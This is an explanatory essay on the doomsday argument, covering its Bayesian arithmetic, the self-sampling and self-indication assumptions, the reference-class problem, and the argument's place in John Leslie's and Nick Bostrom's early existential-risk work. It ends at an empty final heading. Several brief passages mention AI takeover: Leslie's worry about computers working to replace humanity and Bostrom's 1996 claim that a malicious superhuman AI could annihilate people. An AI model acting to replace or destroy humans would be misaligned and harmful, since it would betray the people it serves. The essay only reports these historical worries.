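# The doomsday argument and the founding of existential-risk studies

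## The argument and the field it is said to have helped found

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how many humans will ever live. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity lasts for millions of years, the final count could run into the hundreds of trillions, and everyone alive today will have lived near the beginning. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, people alive today have a fairly ordinary place in the order of human births. Defenders of the argument hold that a person's place in that order is evidence for the shorter history. They conclude that people should consider early extinction more likely than they would from thinking about wars, plagues and asteroids alone.

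The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, the philosopher John Leslie first published it in 1989, seven years before his book on human extinction, *The End of the World*. In 1993, another astrophysicist, Richard Gott, published a version he had arrived at independently, which predicts how long a thing will last only from how long it has already lasted.

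In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) name Leslie among the main contributors to the founding of existential-risk studies, the academic study of threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. They date the unified field to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had already published repeatedly on the doomsday argument. Some of the same people therefore worked on both the argument and the field. Whether the argument itself contributed to the field is a separate question, and hard to answer without knowing what the argument can establish.

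### The calculation

A person's birth rank is their position in the birth order of all humans who will ever live. Estimates for someone alive now vary. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, used 60 billion. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, use about 50 billion and point out that the figure depends on which prehistoric ancestors count as human. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, uses 100 billion and allows for an error of a factor of three either way. The calculation below also uses 100 billion.

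Bostrom used two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live. On "short", the total is 200 billion, and on "long", it is 200 trillion. Real uncertainty covers a range of totals, but two are enough to show how the argument works. A world of 12 billion people who each live 80 years has 150 million births a year. At that rate, the remaining 100 billion births on "short" would take under 700 years, and those on "long" would take about 1.3 million years.

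The next step is to assign prior probabilities, the ones a person holds before thinking about birth rank, such as 5% for "short" and 95% for "long". These have to come from ordinary evidence about what might kill everybody. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) insists that a believer in the doomsday argument must get them from the same assessment of hazards as anybody else.

The step that carries the weight is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers in one's reference class. The reference class is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random sample. Suppose for the moment that it contains all humans, past, present and future. Then the probability of having birth rank r, if N humans ever live, is

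P(rank = r | total = N) = 1/N if r ≤ N, and 0 if r > N.

For the 100 billionth human this comes to one in 200 billion on "short" and one in 200 trillion on "long". The rank is 1,000 times more probable on "short", and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, converts that ratio into a new probability:

P(short | rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion)

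Multiplying the numerator and denominator by 200 trillion gives 50 ÷ 50.95, or about 98%. The odds have shifted from 19 to 1 against an early end to more than 50 to 1 in favor of one.

The exact birth rank does not affect the result. As the formula of Brewer and colleagues shows, the rank only rules out totals smaller than itself, so a rank of 50 billion or 60 billion gives the same 98%. The result depends on being among the first 200 billion people, which is true of everybody under "short" but only one person in a thousand under "long".

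The 98% also depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. With a prior of one in a million on "short", the same ratio of 1,000 yields a posterior of only about 0.1%. With the 5% prior but a long total of 2 trillion instead of 200 trillion, the ratio falls to 10 and the posterior is about 34%. If the argument is sound, people who ignored their birth rank have underestimated the chance of an early end. The size of that chance depends on their prior and on which futures they considered.

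### Treating oneself as a random sample

The reasoning is usually made attractive by an analogy with urns, which Bostrom gave in the early paper *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. One urn holds ten balls and the other a million, each set numbered from 1, and you don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and get number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so if the odds were even before the draw, the probability that the left urn is the small one is now 99.999%. Hardly anyone objects to this inference, but it is hard to apply to the people now alive because nobody drew them from an urn.

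Bostrom answers that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) is a rule for setting conditional probabilities and requires no physical lottery. In one supporting thought experiment, a hundred prisoners sit in a hundred cells. Ninety cells are painted blue on the outside and ten are painted red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, however the prisoners came to be there.

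That case has a fixed number of people, whereas the doomsday argument compares worlds with different numbers. So Bostrom adds a second case, the Incubator, which is a small version of the doomsday argument. A machine creates one person in cell 1, then tosses a fair coin. It stops if the coin lands tails, and creates 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100, if it lands heads. Somebody who knows all this wakes in a cell, steps outside and reads 1 on the door. Under SSA the chance of being in cell 1 was 1% given heads and 100% given tails, so the probability of tails rises from one half to 100/101.

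It is unclear whether the Incubator is close enough to the case of birth rank. Before the door opens in the Incubator, the person knows the set-up but not their own number. It is hard to describe a comparable moment for birth rank, when somebody knows everything relevant about the dangers facing humanity but has no idea roughly when in human history they live. Bostrom treats this as an unresolved point that a sceptic can reasonably use to resist the doomsday argument.

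Carter's own reasoning may also have been more cautious than the urn version. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter starts from the idea that comparable individuals within one civilisation deserve comparable weight in advance, and infers that a much larger number of future births is unlikely. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* defends a reading on which the update can never move a person's estimate outside the range of chances they initially took seriously. Someone sure that the true chance of doom lay between 1% and 10% could move towards 10%, but never to 98%.

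### The self-indication assumption

Under SSA, a person takes their own existence for granted and considers only their place in the sequence. Many critics think that existence is evidence too. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. A history with a thousand times as many people has a thousand times as many places that person might have filled.

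In the example, SIA multiplies each prior by the number of people. "Short" gets 0.05 × 200 billion, which is 10 billion, and "long" gets 0.95 × 200 trillion, which is 190 trillion. The probability of "short" falls to about one in 19,000. The evidence of birth rank then favours "short" by a factor of 1,000, which returns the odds to 1 to 19.

| Stage of reasoning | Short (200 billion) | Long (200 trillion) |
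|---|---|---|
| Prior, from ordinary evidence | 5% | 95% |
| Birth rank under SSA, without SIA | 98% | 2% |
| SIA, before considering birth rank | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| SIA and birth rank together | 5% | 95% |

The cancellation is exact for any total N at least as large as the birth rank, because SIA multiplies the prior by N and learning the birth rank multiplies it by 1/N, which leaves the prior unchanged. Dennis Dieks raised the idea in 1992, and Kopf, Krtous and Page demonstrated it in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994). They sent their draft to Carter, Leslie and Gott, who all continued to disagree.

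Simpson calls this line of reply the most widely accepted refutation of the doomsday argument. Bostrom challenged it with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In the story, physicists have two equally well-supported theories left, one of which implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as the other does. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the more populous theory is already a trillion times more likely. Nobody in the story knows their rank among all the observers in the cosmos, so no doomsday shift offsets SIA's preference for that theory. Bostrom finds the philosopher's conclusion absurd and rejects SIA. He also thinks the doomsday argument fails, so he has to find another explanation of what is wrong with it.

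Simpson disagrees that SIA would settle the matter, and recovers the shift by placing humanity among many inhabited planets. Each planet is like an urn of balls numbered from 1 upwards. If all the urns are emptied into one container, a ball drawn from it is more likely to have a low number if the urns were small, however many balls there are in total. For a birth rank r, Simpson derives a probability density of r/N² for the human total N, which gives even odds that the total will exceed 2r, or 200 billion. But the shift depends on holding the total number of observers fixed while the number of planets varies. If the number of planets is fixed instead, SIA favours worlds with populous planets by just enough to cancel the shift.

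Brewer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Simpson's by a different route. They describe a reasoner, Alice, in complete detail, including her birth rank. Only one position in history could then be Alice's, so the probability that she exists does not grow with N, the number of people who ever live, provided that history lasts long enough to reach her. They multiply this probability by 1/N, the chance of selecting her from all those people, which gives the doomsday factor. If her description omits her birth rank, a factor of N does appear, but learning the rank then introduces a second 1/N that cancels it. The result depends on the selection step. The statistician Radford Neal, on whose work they build, conditions on Alice's existence alone and finds no shift.

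### Why the reference class matters

The argument so far takes the reference class to be all of humanity, and the ratio of 1,000 depends on that choice. Suppose instead that a person counts as a random sample only from people born in the same century. "Short" and "long" differ only in later centuries, so the class is the same size under both. The ratio is then 1, and the 5% probability does not change.

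There are limits on the choice of reference class. Bostrom excludes rocks, since nobody could be unsure whether they are a rock. A class can also be too narrow. If it included only people born on the same day as oneself or later, people at every date in history would find themselves suspiciously early and have grounds to expect the end at any moment. Many classes lie between these extremes. Bostrom compares the class of all humans with the class of humans who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, and assumes that the two will die out together. Starting from the same prior, the two classes still give different probabilities for the same catastrophe.

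Simpson thinks the worry comes mostly from choosing reference classes with hindsight. A class that begins with the invention of nuclear weapons makes everyone alive today look early, but people pick that landmark because it is recent, and they cannot know which ones will come soon.

Brewer and colleagues go further and argue that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. If one widens it from *Homo sapiens* to the whole genus *Homo*, the factor becomes one over the size of the genus. This equals the original doomsday factor, one over the number of *Homo sapiens*, multiplied by the fraction of the genus that is *Homo sapiens*.

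This works only if one's opinion about that fraction is independent of one's opinion about the total number of humans. Suppose the class also contains 200 quadrillion alien observers, whose number does not depend on humanity's fate. The chance of being any particular human is then nearly the same on "short" and "long", so the ratio drops from 1,000 to about 1.001 and the shift almost disappears. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of dependence between the unknowns is normal. The reference-class problem then becomes a problem of choosing priors, which is just as hard to settle.

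### Existential risk and the people who study it

Bostrom (2002), as quoted by Beard and Torres, defines an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction, but also a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if people survive for another million years. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the second half of the definition measures catastrophe by lost future value, based on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people do not share. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to transcend their biological limits.

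The definition does not match the conclusion of the doomsday argument, which is about the number of members in a reference class. Two hundred trillion people could live and die in permanent stagnation, which would be an existential catastrophe even though "long" was true. The total could also stop at 200 billion without any catastrophe, for example if humans turned themselves into beings so different that they belonged to another reference class, a possibility Bostrom mentions. A smaller population would also spread the same number of births over a far longer time. Someone who fully accepted the 98% would still have to argue separately that an existential catastrophe was coming.

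Existential-risk studies is a small academic field that draws on philosophy, computer science, environmental science, disaster studies and public policy. Its dedicated centres have included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in April 2024. Much of the field's early research followed what Beard and Torres call an etiological approach, in which researchers take each possible cause (a supervolcano, an engineered pandemic, a badly designed artificial intelligence), trace the steps from it to global disaster, and look for a way to interrupt them. Some accounts give the field much older roots. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) covers seventy-five years of attempts to avert nuclear, environmental and technological threats.

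### Four things a founding role could mean

The weakest claim is that the argument motivated people. Someone encounters it, finds the conclusion alarming or cannot work out what is wrong with it, and spends a career studying human extinction. The argument need not be sound, and the person need not believe it. The evidence would be what people said had brought them to the subject and what they had been writing about earlier.

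Bostrom's annotated *Preprint archive* describes the doomsday argument as probably invalid but valuable as a test case for theories of observation selection effects, the biases that arise because some outcomes leave no one to observe them. Such theories are also useful in cosmology. If the universe is so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere in it, cosmologists can test a theory only by working out how common their own observations would be among all observers, and Bostrom argues that they need something like SSA to do this. A method practised on the doomsday argument can therefore remain useful even if the argument is invalid. But Carter was publishing on the anthropic principle in cosmology by 1974, years before he thought of the doomsday argument, so a researcher who corrects for observation selection effects may be drawing on anthropic reasoning in general and not on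 reasoning from birth rank.

The argument might also have supplied a probability estimate. Simpson's paper is a clear example. It uses reasoning from birth rank to estimate a 0.2% annual risk of global catastrophe for the coming century, which compounds to about 18% over a hundred years. Many other writers have estimated the probability of human extinction, but the argument supplied those estimates only if they would have been different had the writers never heard of birth ranks.

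The strongest claim would be that the field depends on the argument as a premise, so that a decisive refutation would weaken the case for studying existential risk at all. Testing this means checking whether the conclusions of the founding texts still follow without the argument. A founder could have discussed the argument, or even accepted it, without the field depending on it.

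## John Leslie's The End of the World, 1996

John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) surveys the ways humanity could die out. Routledge advertised it as the first comprehensive survey of potential catastrophes. Leslie, a philosopher who taught at the University of Guelph in Ontario, used the doomsday argument in the book to revise an actual probability estimate. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, he had heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler.

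Leslie spends the first two chapters on dangers ("War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers"), the third on judging the risks, and the fourth on why anyone should want human history to continue. He does not present the doomsday argument until chapter 5, and he tests it against objections in chapter 6. The final chapter covers the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. Without chapters 5 and 6, the book would still list ways humanity could go extinct and make a moral case for preventing it.

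### The catalogue of dangers

Ronald Bracewell, an engineer at Stanford, set out Leslie's full list of risks in a review for Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie thought people already recognised seven of them: nuclear, biological and chemical warfare, ozone loss, greenhouse warming, pollution and disease. He thought they often overlooked the rest. The natural ones included volcanic eruptions, asteroids and nearby supernovae. The man-made ones included an unwillingness to rear children and the creation of a new big bang in a laboratory. The natural and man-made lists both ended with "something-we-know-not-what".

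In *The end is nigh*, an article published a month before the book, Leslie (1996) explained how some of these could kill everybody. People can use gene splicing to make essentially new diseases, which they can spread as aerosols. An aggressor might vaccinate its own population first, but the vaccine might fail. Leslie also worried about natural disease. When myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every 1,000 infected rabbits. The same survival rate among the 5.7 billion people alive in 1996 would have left about 11 million, so the example is better evidence for a collapse than for extinction. In *'Doom soon' scenarios*, Leslie (2002) reported that Australian researchers had accidentally created a mousepox that killed every infected mouse. By then he considered biological warfare the most likely cause of human extinction.

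Leslie feared a runaway process in which warming releases methane from land and continental shelves, and the methane causes more warming. He described methane as some 30 times as powerful a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide, molecule for molecule. He complained that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had rejected worst-case estimates to reach a consensus that would sway politicians.

Leslie also considered disasters that physics experiments might cause. Space may contain a field that is stable only against small disturbances, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. A violent enough particle collision could dislodge the field at one point, and the change would then spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy the galaxy. Collisions between cosmic rays have already reached far higher energies than any accelerator, apparently without doing this, so Leslie thought that only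 much more powerful experiments could be dangerous. In 2002 he estimated that existing accelerators were below the known safe limit by a factor of perhaps several million, and he allowed that the danger might be illusory. He found cosmic rays less reassuring about a second accident, in which a lump of quark matter converts everything it touches into more of itself, because cosmic rays would make only minuscule lumps, high in the atmosphere, which might decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow.

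Nanotechnology could produce a "grey goo" of tiny self-copying machines, but Leslie thought this was probably two or three centuries away. He saw full-sized computers as a nearer danger. They already helped to control nuclear weapons, and essential information systems might break down catastrophically. Artificial intelligence researchers often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and several thought it might be good if computers then replaced everybody. Leslie objected that a computer, however smart, might not be conscious, in which case its life would not be worth living. He therefore worried about both people who would welcome being replaced and computers that might work towards replacing them.

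The oddest risks on Leslie's list come from philosophy. They include negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering and gives no weight to adding happiness, and Schopenhauer's pessimism. A world without people contains no human suffering, so a consistent negative utilitarian might welcome it. Leslie also blamed philosophers who treat ethics as a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people happen to exist. He admitted that such doctrines would threaten human survival only if people listened to philosophers.

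### From 5% to 40%

Leslie needed a probability from ordinary evidence before he could apply the doomsday argument. In *The end is nigh* he put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5% and called this a "guesstimate". Bracewell was disappointed that, after so much technical discussion, Leslie only reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie had declined to combine the separate risks mathematically because their total could not exceed 100%. This is a poor reason, since independent risks are not combined by adding them. Three independent risks of 10% each leave a 73% chance of escaping them all (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the combined risk is 27%. A better defence would have been that nobody knew the individual probabilities well enough for the calculation to mean much.

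The doomsday argument then raises the 5%. Reilly (1998) called this effect "risk inflation" in *The Long View*. When a long future no longer looks nearly certain, dangers that seemed too speculative to worry about become more serious. But the argument doesn't identify the danger, so anyone who accepts it still needs something like Leslie's first two chapters to know what to prevent.

After applying the argument, Leslie raised the risk from 5% to 40%. The original odds were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the new odds were 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds, is therefore

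(2/3) ÷ (1/19) ≈ 12.7.

This is tiny compared with the factor of 1,000 in the simple calculation, which turns 5% into 98%, and with the factors that Leslie's own figures imply. He pointed out that roughly one in ten of all humans born so far are alive now, and that this proportion would stay about the same if humanity died out soon. If humanity survived for many centuries or colonised the galaxy, people alive now might be one in 10,000 of all humans, or fewer than one in ten million. Applied at full strength, these comparisons give factors of 1,000 and a million.

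| Basis | Bayes factor | Risk, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate printed in the book | 8.1 | 30% |
| Leslie's article of February 1996 | 12.7 | 40% |
| One in ten against one in 10,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| One in ten against one in ten million | 1,000,000 | 99.998% |

The first row is the figure people usually quote. Bracewell reports that in the book Leslie called the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith, 1998) reports a private explanation from Leslie that the remaining 30% was his estimate of the risk after the doomsday argument, and that his estimate before it was 5%. It is unclear why the article has 40%. "Perhaps as high as" makes 70% the top of a range, and a 60% chance of survival would fit within it. Both numbers are rough guesses, and the ten-point difference between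 them probably means little.

Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, quotes Leslie as calling the next century and a half "a period of grave danger", after which humanity would have an excellent chance of lasting for many more millennia. If most possible histories are either short or extremely long, evidence against the long ones raises the probability of the short ones, so an argument about the total number of births can become a warning about the next few centuries.

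Leslie did not think the warning was a reason for despair. Precautions reduce the ordinary risk, and the doomsday argument multiplies whatever odds remain. If precautions halved the prior risk from 5% to 2.5%, the same factor would raise it to about 25% instead of 40%. He hoped that people who accepted the higher estimate would support nuclear disarmament, an early-warning system for meteors and more care with high-energy physics.

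### An undetermined future

Leslie told Smith that he had stopped at 30% because he believed the universe might well be indeterministic to a significant extent. In a deterministic world, the number of humans who will ever live is already fixed, though nobody knows it. In an indeterministic world, that number may still be open, in which case there is no settled total for the birth rank to be evidence about. Similarly, if you draw ball number 7 from an urn of ten, and a coin toss will later decide whether another 990 balls go in, your draw is no evidence about how the coin will land.

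In *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, Leslie (1997) accepted that the argument is weaker if there is no "fact of the matter" about how many humans will have existed. He thought it could still give people reason not to believe that a long future "is as good as determined".

There are two ways to be 95% confident that humanity will survive. One person might think that existing facts already guarantee either survival or extinction, and that they probably guarantee survival. Another might think that existing facts leave the outcome open, with a real 5% chance of disaster, much as a radioactive atom has some chance of decaying in the next hour. Leslie's qualified argument gives the first person a reason to be less confident, but it has much less effect on the second person's confidence because that person never believed the outcome was settled.

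His own estimates fall between these cases. His article has no formula for the reduction, but a crude weighted average suggests its size. Averaging an unrevised 5% with a fully revised 98% produces 40% if the revised figure has a weight of 38%, and 30% if it has a weight of 27%. By this estimate, Leslie was applying well under half of the doomsday shift. Indeterminism in physics would justify such a discount only if it affected the events on which survival depends. A random mutation in a virus might be one such event, but it is hard to say how much of human history depends on this kind of chance.

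Leslie restated the argument three years after the book in *Risking human extinction* (1999), together with its weakened form, which allows for a world that is "probably indeterministic". He argued that people who accept even this version should take the threats more seriously and be more reluctant to believe that humans will survive for very long. His list of threats had hardly changed, and still included replacement by computers and the many philosophers who see no duty to keep humanity going. Yet he concluded that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

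Leslie was more pessimistic in the 2002 article. He put the chance of humans surviving for millions of years at about 80% before considering Carter's point, then concluded that "doom soon" quite probably awaits the human race. By "soon" he meant before galactic colonisation had got properly started, so the estimate is not directly comparable with his earlier ones for five centuries. The article also omits his qualification about indeterminism. He restored it in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), writing that the argument may not deliver a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

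### Who would count as human

Leslie was much less worried about the reference class. In passages that Bostrom quotes, he suggests that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it" and that the right class depends on the question. Someone interested in the future of two-armed humans can count only them, and someone who wants to include descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence can count them too. Bostrom compares this to an urn of balls in many shades of red, where you can answer both how many are pale pink and how many are anything from pink to purple.

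Leslie thought the issue hardly arose for the next few centuries. Those centuries would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, and people were unlikely to transfer human thought processes to machines in a way that would make anyone call the machines human. Bostrom objects that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of the twenty-first century. If such machines belong in the reference class, their arrival could end the biological species without ending the series of observers. The doomsday argument would then be no evidence that humans in particular were about to be replaced, although Leslie's ethical objection to replacement would still stand.

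Very narrow reference classes, such as everybody born in a particular week or later, remain a problem. Leslie allowed them, on a suggestion from Carter, because the prior probability that humanity will end in any given week is so small that even a large shift leaves it small. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replies that the class can shrink indefinitely while the evidence for the prior stays the same, so although a low prior might offset one shift, it cannot offset shifts of every size.

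### Why prolong human history?

In his fourth chapter, Leslie responds to people who would accept the risk estimates but ask why they should care. If everybody died painlessly, the people who would otherwise have been born would never exist to complain. Many philosophers infer that nobody would have wronged them, since merely possible people cannot have a right to be born. Leslie thought this was a bad reason to deny that extinction would be a tragedy.

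Reilly considered the ethics the most valuable part of the book. He reports that Leslie's main target was John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which bases a just society on fairness between people. Leslie argued that fairness creates no particular duty to improve people's overall well-being, and no reason to prefer a large population to a small one or even to none. Nobody is treated unfairly in a world without people, so if its emptiness is still a loss, an ethical theory needs to give some weight to the good lives people could have lived there.

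Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, complained that Leslie had neglected a well-known problem for this commitment, the repugnant conclusion. If extra good lives make the world better, and enough small gains can outweigh any large one, then a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population whose members all flourish. A defender of Leslie could deny that the gains add up this way, but would then need another account of how much the missing lives matter.

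In the last chapter, Leslie applies the ethics to nuclear war. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Leslie listed the dilemma among the risks from philosophy, presumably because it can make selfishness look like the only rational policy. Nuclear revenge raises a related difficulty. A threat to retaliate may deter an attack, but once the missiles have landed, retaliation cannot bring anyone back and may kill the survivors elsewhere. Reilly mentions whether to answer a first strike as one of the decisions that could determine whether humanity survives.

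The case for preventing extinction does not depend on birth rank. If extinction would prevent trillions of good lives, a 5% chance of it within five centuries is already an excellent reason to act. Tännsjö, for example, sympathised in his review with the main thrust of the book but found the doomsday argument unconvincing.

### The reviews and the charge of illusion

Other reviewers were just as divided about the argument. The philosopher Antony Flew, whom Smith quotes, called it "manifestly valid" without elaborating. Leslie gave Bostrom a list of other supporters, including the philosophers J.J.C. Smart and Michael Lockwood. Lubbock, in *The Odds on Doomsday*, warned against dismissing it as mere mathematical manipulation. John Allemang, in Quill and Quire's *The End of the World*, admired the detail of the risk survey but thought Leslie gave the doomsday argument too much space. Bracewell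 found the theoretical reasoning fuzzy but said it was pointless to care, because the urgent question was whether institutions could restrain population growth.

A common objection is that a Roman could have used the same reasoning and would have been wrong. As Reilly tells it, Leslie replied that the Roman did live unusually early. Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, makes the reply more precise by noting that if everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% of them will be right. The method can therefore be reasonable even though it misleads the people who come first.

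Mark Greenberg, who had just left the philosophy and law faculties at Oxford for the US Department of Justice, went further in the London Review of Books in July 1999. He called the doomsday argument a case study in "probabilistic illusion" and said the illusion lay in the idea that people can treat themselves as typical.

His main objection starts with someone drawing number 3 from an urn that holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls. The draw favours the smaller total only if every ball was equally likely to be selected. If balls 11 to 100 are so heavy that they always sink out of reach, number 3 is equally likely with either total. It must also be certain that an urn with only ten balls would contain number 3. If the ten could be any ten of the hundred, drawing number 3 is again no evidence about the total.

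Greenberg argues that human births cannot meet both conditions. If you could have been born at any point in a history of thousands of billions of people, you might well not have existed in a history of only 100 billion, and the second condition fails. If instead the first 100 billion people would be the same individuals however long humanity lasts, you were certain to be among them, so your birth rank is equally likely whether doom comes soon or late.

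Greenberg also shows that Leslie's talk of being "exceptionally early" is a poor guide to the probabilities. If an urn contains either 20 or 40 names and yours is drawn 20th, this favours 20 names, even though 20th is an ordinary position among 40. This is a sound objection to Leslie's informal wording. It weakens the version with the self-sampling assumption (SSA) less, because that version compares likelihoods directly and doesn't depend on a position being exceptional.

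Leslie's best reply is that a person should take their own existence as given. In the book, he argued that the relevant probability was that of finding oneself in the twentieth century "granted that one had in fact been born into the human species". When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, he insisted that only the actual course of history matters. Greenberg thought this begged the question, but the reply has more merit than he allowed. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* describes a case in which a coin toss determines whether ten people are created or one. Leslie holds that anyone who then finds themselves alive should still think heads and tails equally likely, because merely possible people never find themselves anywhere. On this view, you need not show that you would have existed in the shorter history. You know that you are somebody in the actual history, whichever it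 is, and can ask how likely such a person is to be among the first 100 billion.

The book's amnesia case shows how birth rank could be evidence. Imagine that you have forgotten your rank and know only that the total number of humans who will ever live is either small or large. If you discovered a rank above the small total, you would know that the large one was correct. To be coherent, you must therefore raise your probability for the small total at least somewhat if you discover a rank below it. This also answers Greenberg's complaint that no observation could have counted against doom. Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, adds that Greenberg confused objective chances with degrees of belief. Even if there was no physical chance that you would have been born in another century, you can be uncertain about your place in history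 and assign probabilities to it.

Sober (2003) rejected this kind of defence in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*. He argued that assumptions about how people come to be a sample have testable consequences, and that the tests disconfirm Leslie's version of the argument. Bostrom would again answer that SSA requires no physical lottery.

So "illusion" is too strong, but Greenberg's dilemma does show that Leslie must assume that being alive is no evidence for a larger population. The self-indication assumption (SIA) holds that it is evidence, and accepting it cancels the doomsday shift. Bostrom, who defended Leslie on most other points, called this objection "somewhat more substantial" than the rest.

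Leslie conceded that if the coin were tossed many times, so that many groups of one and many groups of ten actually existed, people should expect to be in one of the larger groups. The same reasoning could apply to civilisations. If the universe contains known proportions of short-lived and long-lived species, the greater chance of belonging to a populous one offsets the evidence of an early birth rank. Leslie denied that other civilisations undermine the argument, but Bostrom thought he was mistaken.

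## Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning, 1996 to 2002

Nick Bostrom, who supplied many of the replies to Leslie's critics, was at first a critic himself. In November 1996, as a graduate student at the London School of Economics, he told an internet mailing list that he was "busy trying to write a critique" of the doomsday argument. Over the next six years he gave up that critique, defended the argument in print against other critics, and then worked out a theory that allowed him to reject the argument.

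### Which interest came first

According to Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Bostrom grew up in Helsingborg, Sweden, and was a graduate student in Stockholm before he moved to London. In 1996 he joined the online discussion group of the Extropians, transhumanists who hoped technology would end disease and even death, and who imagined humanity colonising the universe. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

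Bostrom's dated messages to the Extropian list give some idea of the order in which his interests developed. On 13 August 1996, in *Re: The great filter* (1996), he recommended an essay by the economist Robin Hanson on the Great Filter, whatever makes it so rare for a lifeless planet to produce a civilisation visible across space. If life had developed independently on Mars, he asked, what could block the conclusion that "our far future is probably doomed"? He also thought it would be interesting to list the ways in which intelligent life could destroy itself. Six days later, in *Re: >H Dilettantism* (1996), he called transhumanism "an idea whose time has come". In September, in *Re: Thinking about the future* (1996), he argued that a single malicious superhuman AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades. He did not mention birth rank in any of these messages.

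Bostrom's earliest known message about the doomsday argument dates from 21 November. A week earlier, Finney (1996), in *Midpoint of history?*, had asked the list about the argument after finding a passing mention of it in Hanson's essay. *Re: Midpoint of history?* (Bostrom, 1996), the reply, shows that Bostrom already knew Leslie's book. He thought Leslie had dealt successfully with the reference class, the issue on which Bostrom would later reject the argument.

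Bostrom was writing about extinction, and about AI as a possible cause of it, three months before his first known writing on the doomsday argument. He may still have become interested in the argument first, because Leslie's book had come out that spring and he could have read it before August. He may also have found the argument in Hanson's essay, if the version he recommended already mentioned it. His interest in technology seems to be older, since Khatchadourian traces it to a 1995 poem about a general who hears a jet overhead and realises that he is obsolete.

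Transhumanism gave Bostrom a reason to take the argument seriously. In a July 1997 message, *The Doomsday Argument*, he called it "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". Transhumanists expected humanity to have an enormous number of descendants, and the argument makes such futures less probable. A year later, in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, Bostrom (1998) described it as probably the most important thing to happen in philosophy for a long time. But in *Re: Doomsday Example*, he said he did not think it showed that doom was likely soon, "or maybe even ever". He thought the name was misleading and that the argument's real use was to constrain which futures, and which theories of the world, are plausible.

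### The critique he abandoned

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) urged philosophers to help forecast the effects of technology and made the doomsday argument his first example. He wrote that he used to think the argument was flawed and that he could explain why, "but I'm not so certain anymore". He revised the paper twice, last in September 1998, so he may have added that remark after the first version, of April 1997.

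Bostrom dated *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* 1996, but it cites lectures from March 1997, so he must have finished it later. A thought experiment in the paper is probably close to his original critique. Four buildings have 100 floors each. Three of them each contain 100 sleeping people, one per floor, and the fourth contains three, one on each of its lowest three floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everybody in it. You wake up knowing all this and discover that you are on the second floor.

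A simple doomsday calculation starts from the 75% chance that the experimenter picked a full building. Only three in 100 residents of a full building live on floors this low, which reduces the probability to 8%. But waking up was already evidence for a full building. Of the 303 sleepers, 300 were in full buildings, so before you knew your floor, you should have been 99% confident that yours was full. Learning that your floor is low then reduces the probability to 75%, where it started. The self-indication assumption (SIA) produces the same cancellation, with merely possible people in place of sleepers.

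Leslie replied, as he did about the coin toss that creates ten people or one, that the experiment could model the human case only if it took place just once. Bostrom came to think that it failed as a model even then, because it happens on an Earth with billions of other people. The more people the experimenter wakes, the larger their share of everyone alive, so finding that you are one of them is evidence that there are many. If nobody existed outside the experiment, you would have no such evidence, and the doomsday shift would remain. In his dissertation, Bostrom thanked Leslie for convincing him he had been wrong "on a crucial point three years ago". He did not name the point, but the date is consistent with this one.

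### Defending the argument against Korb and Oliver

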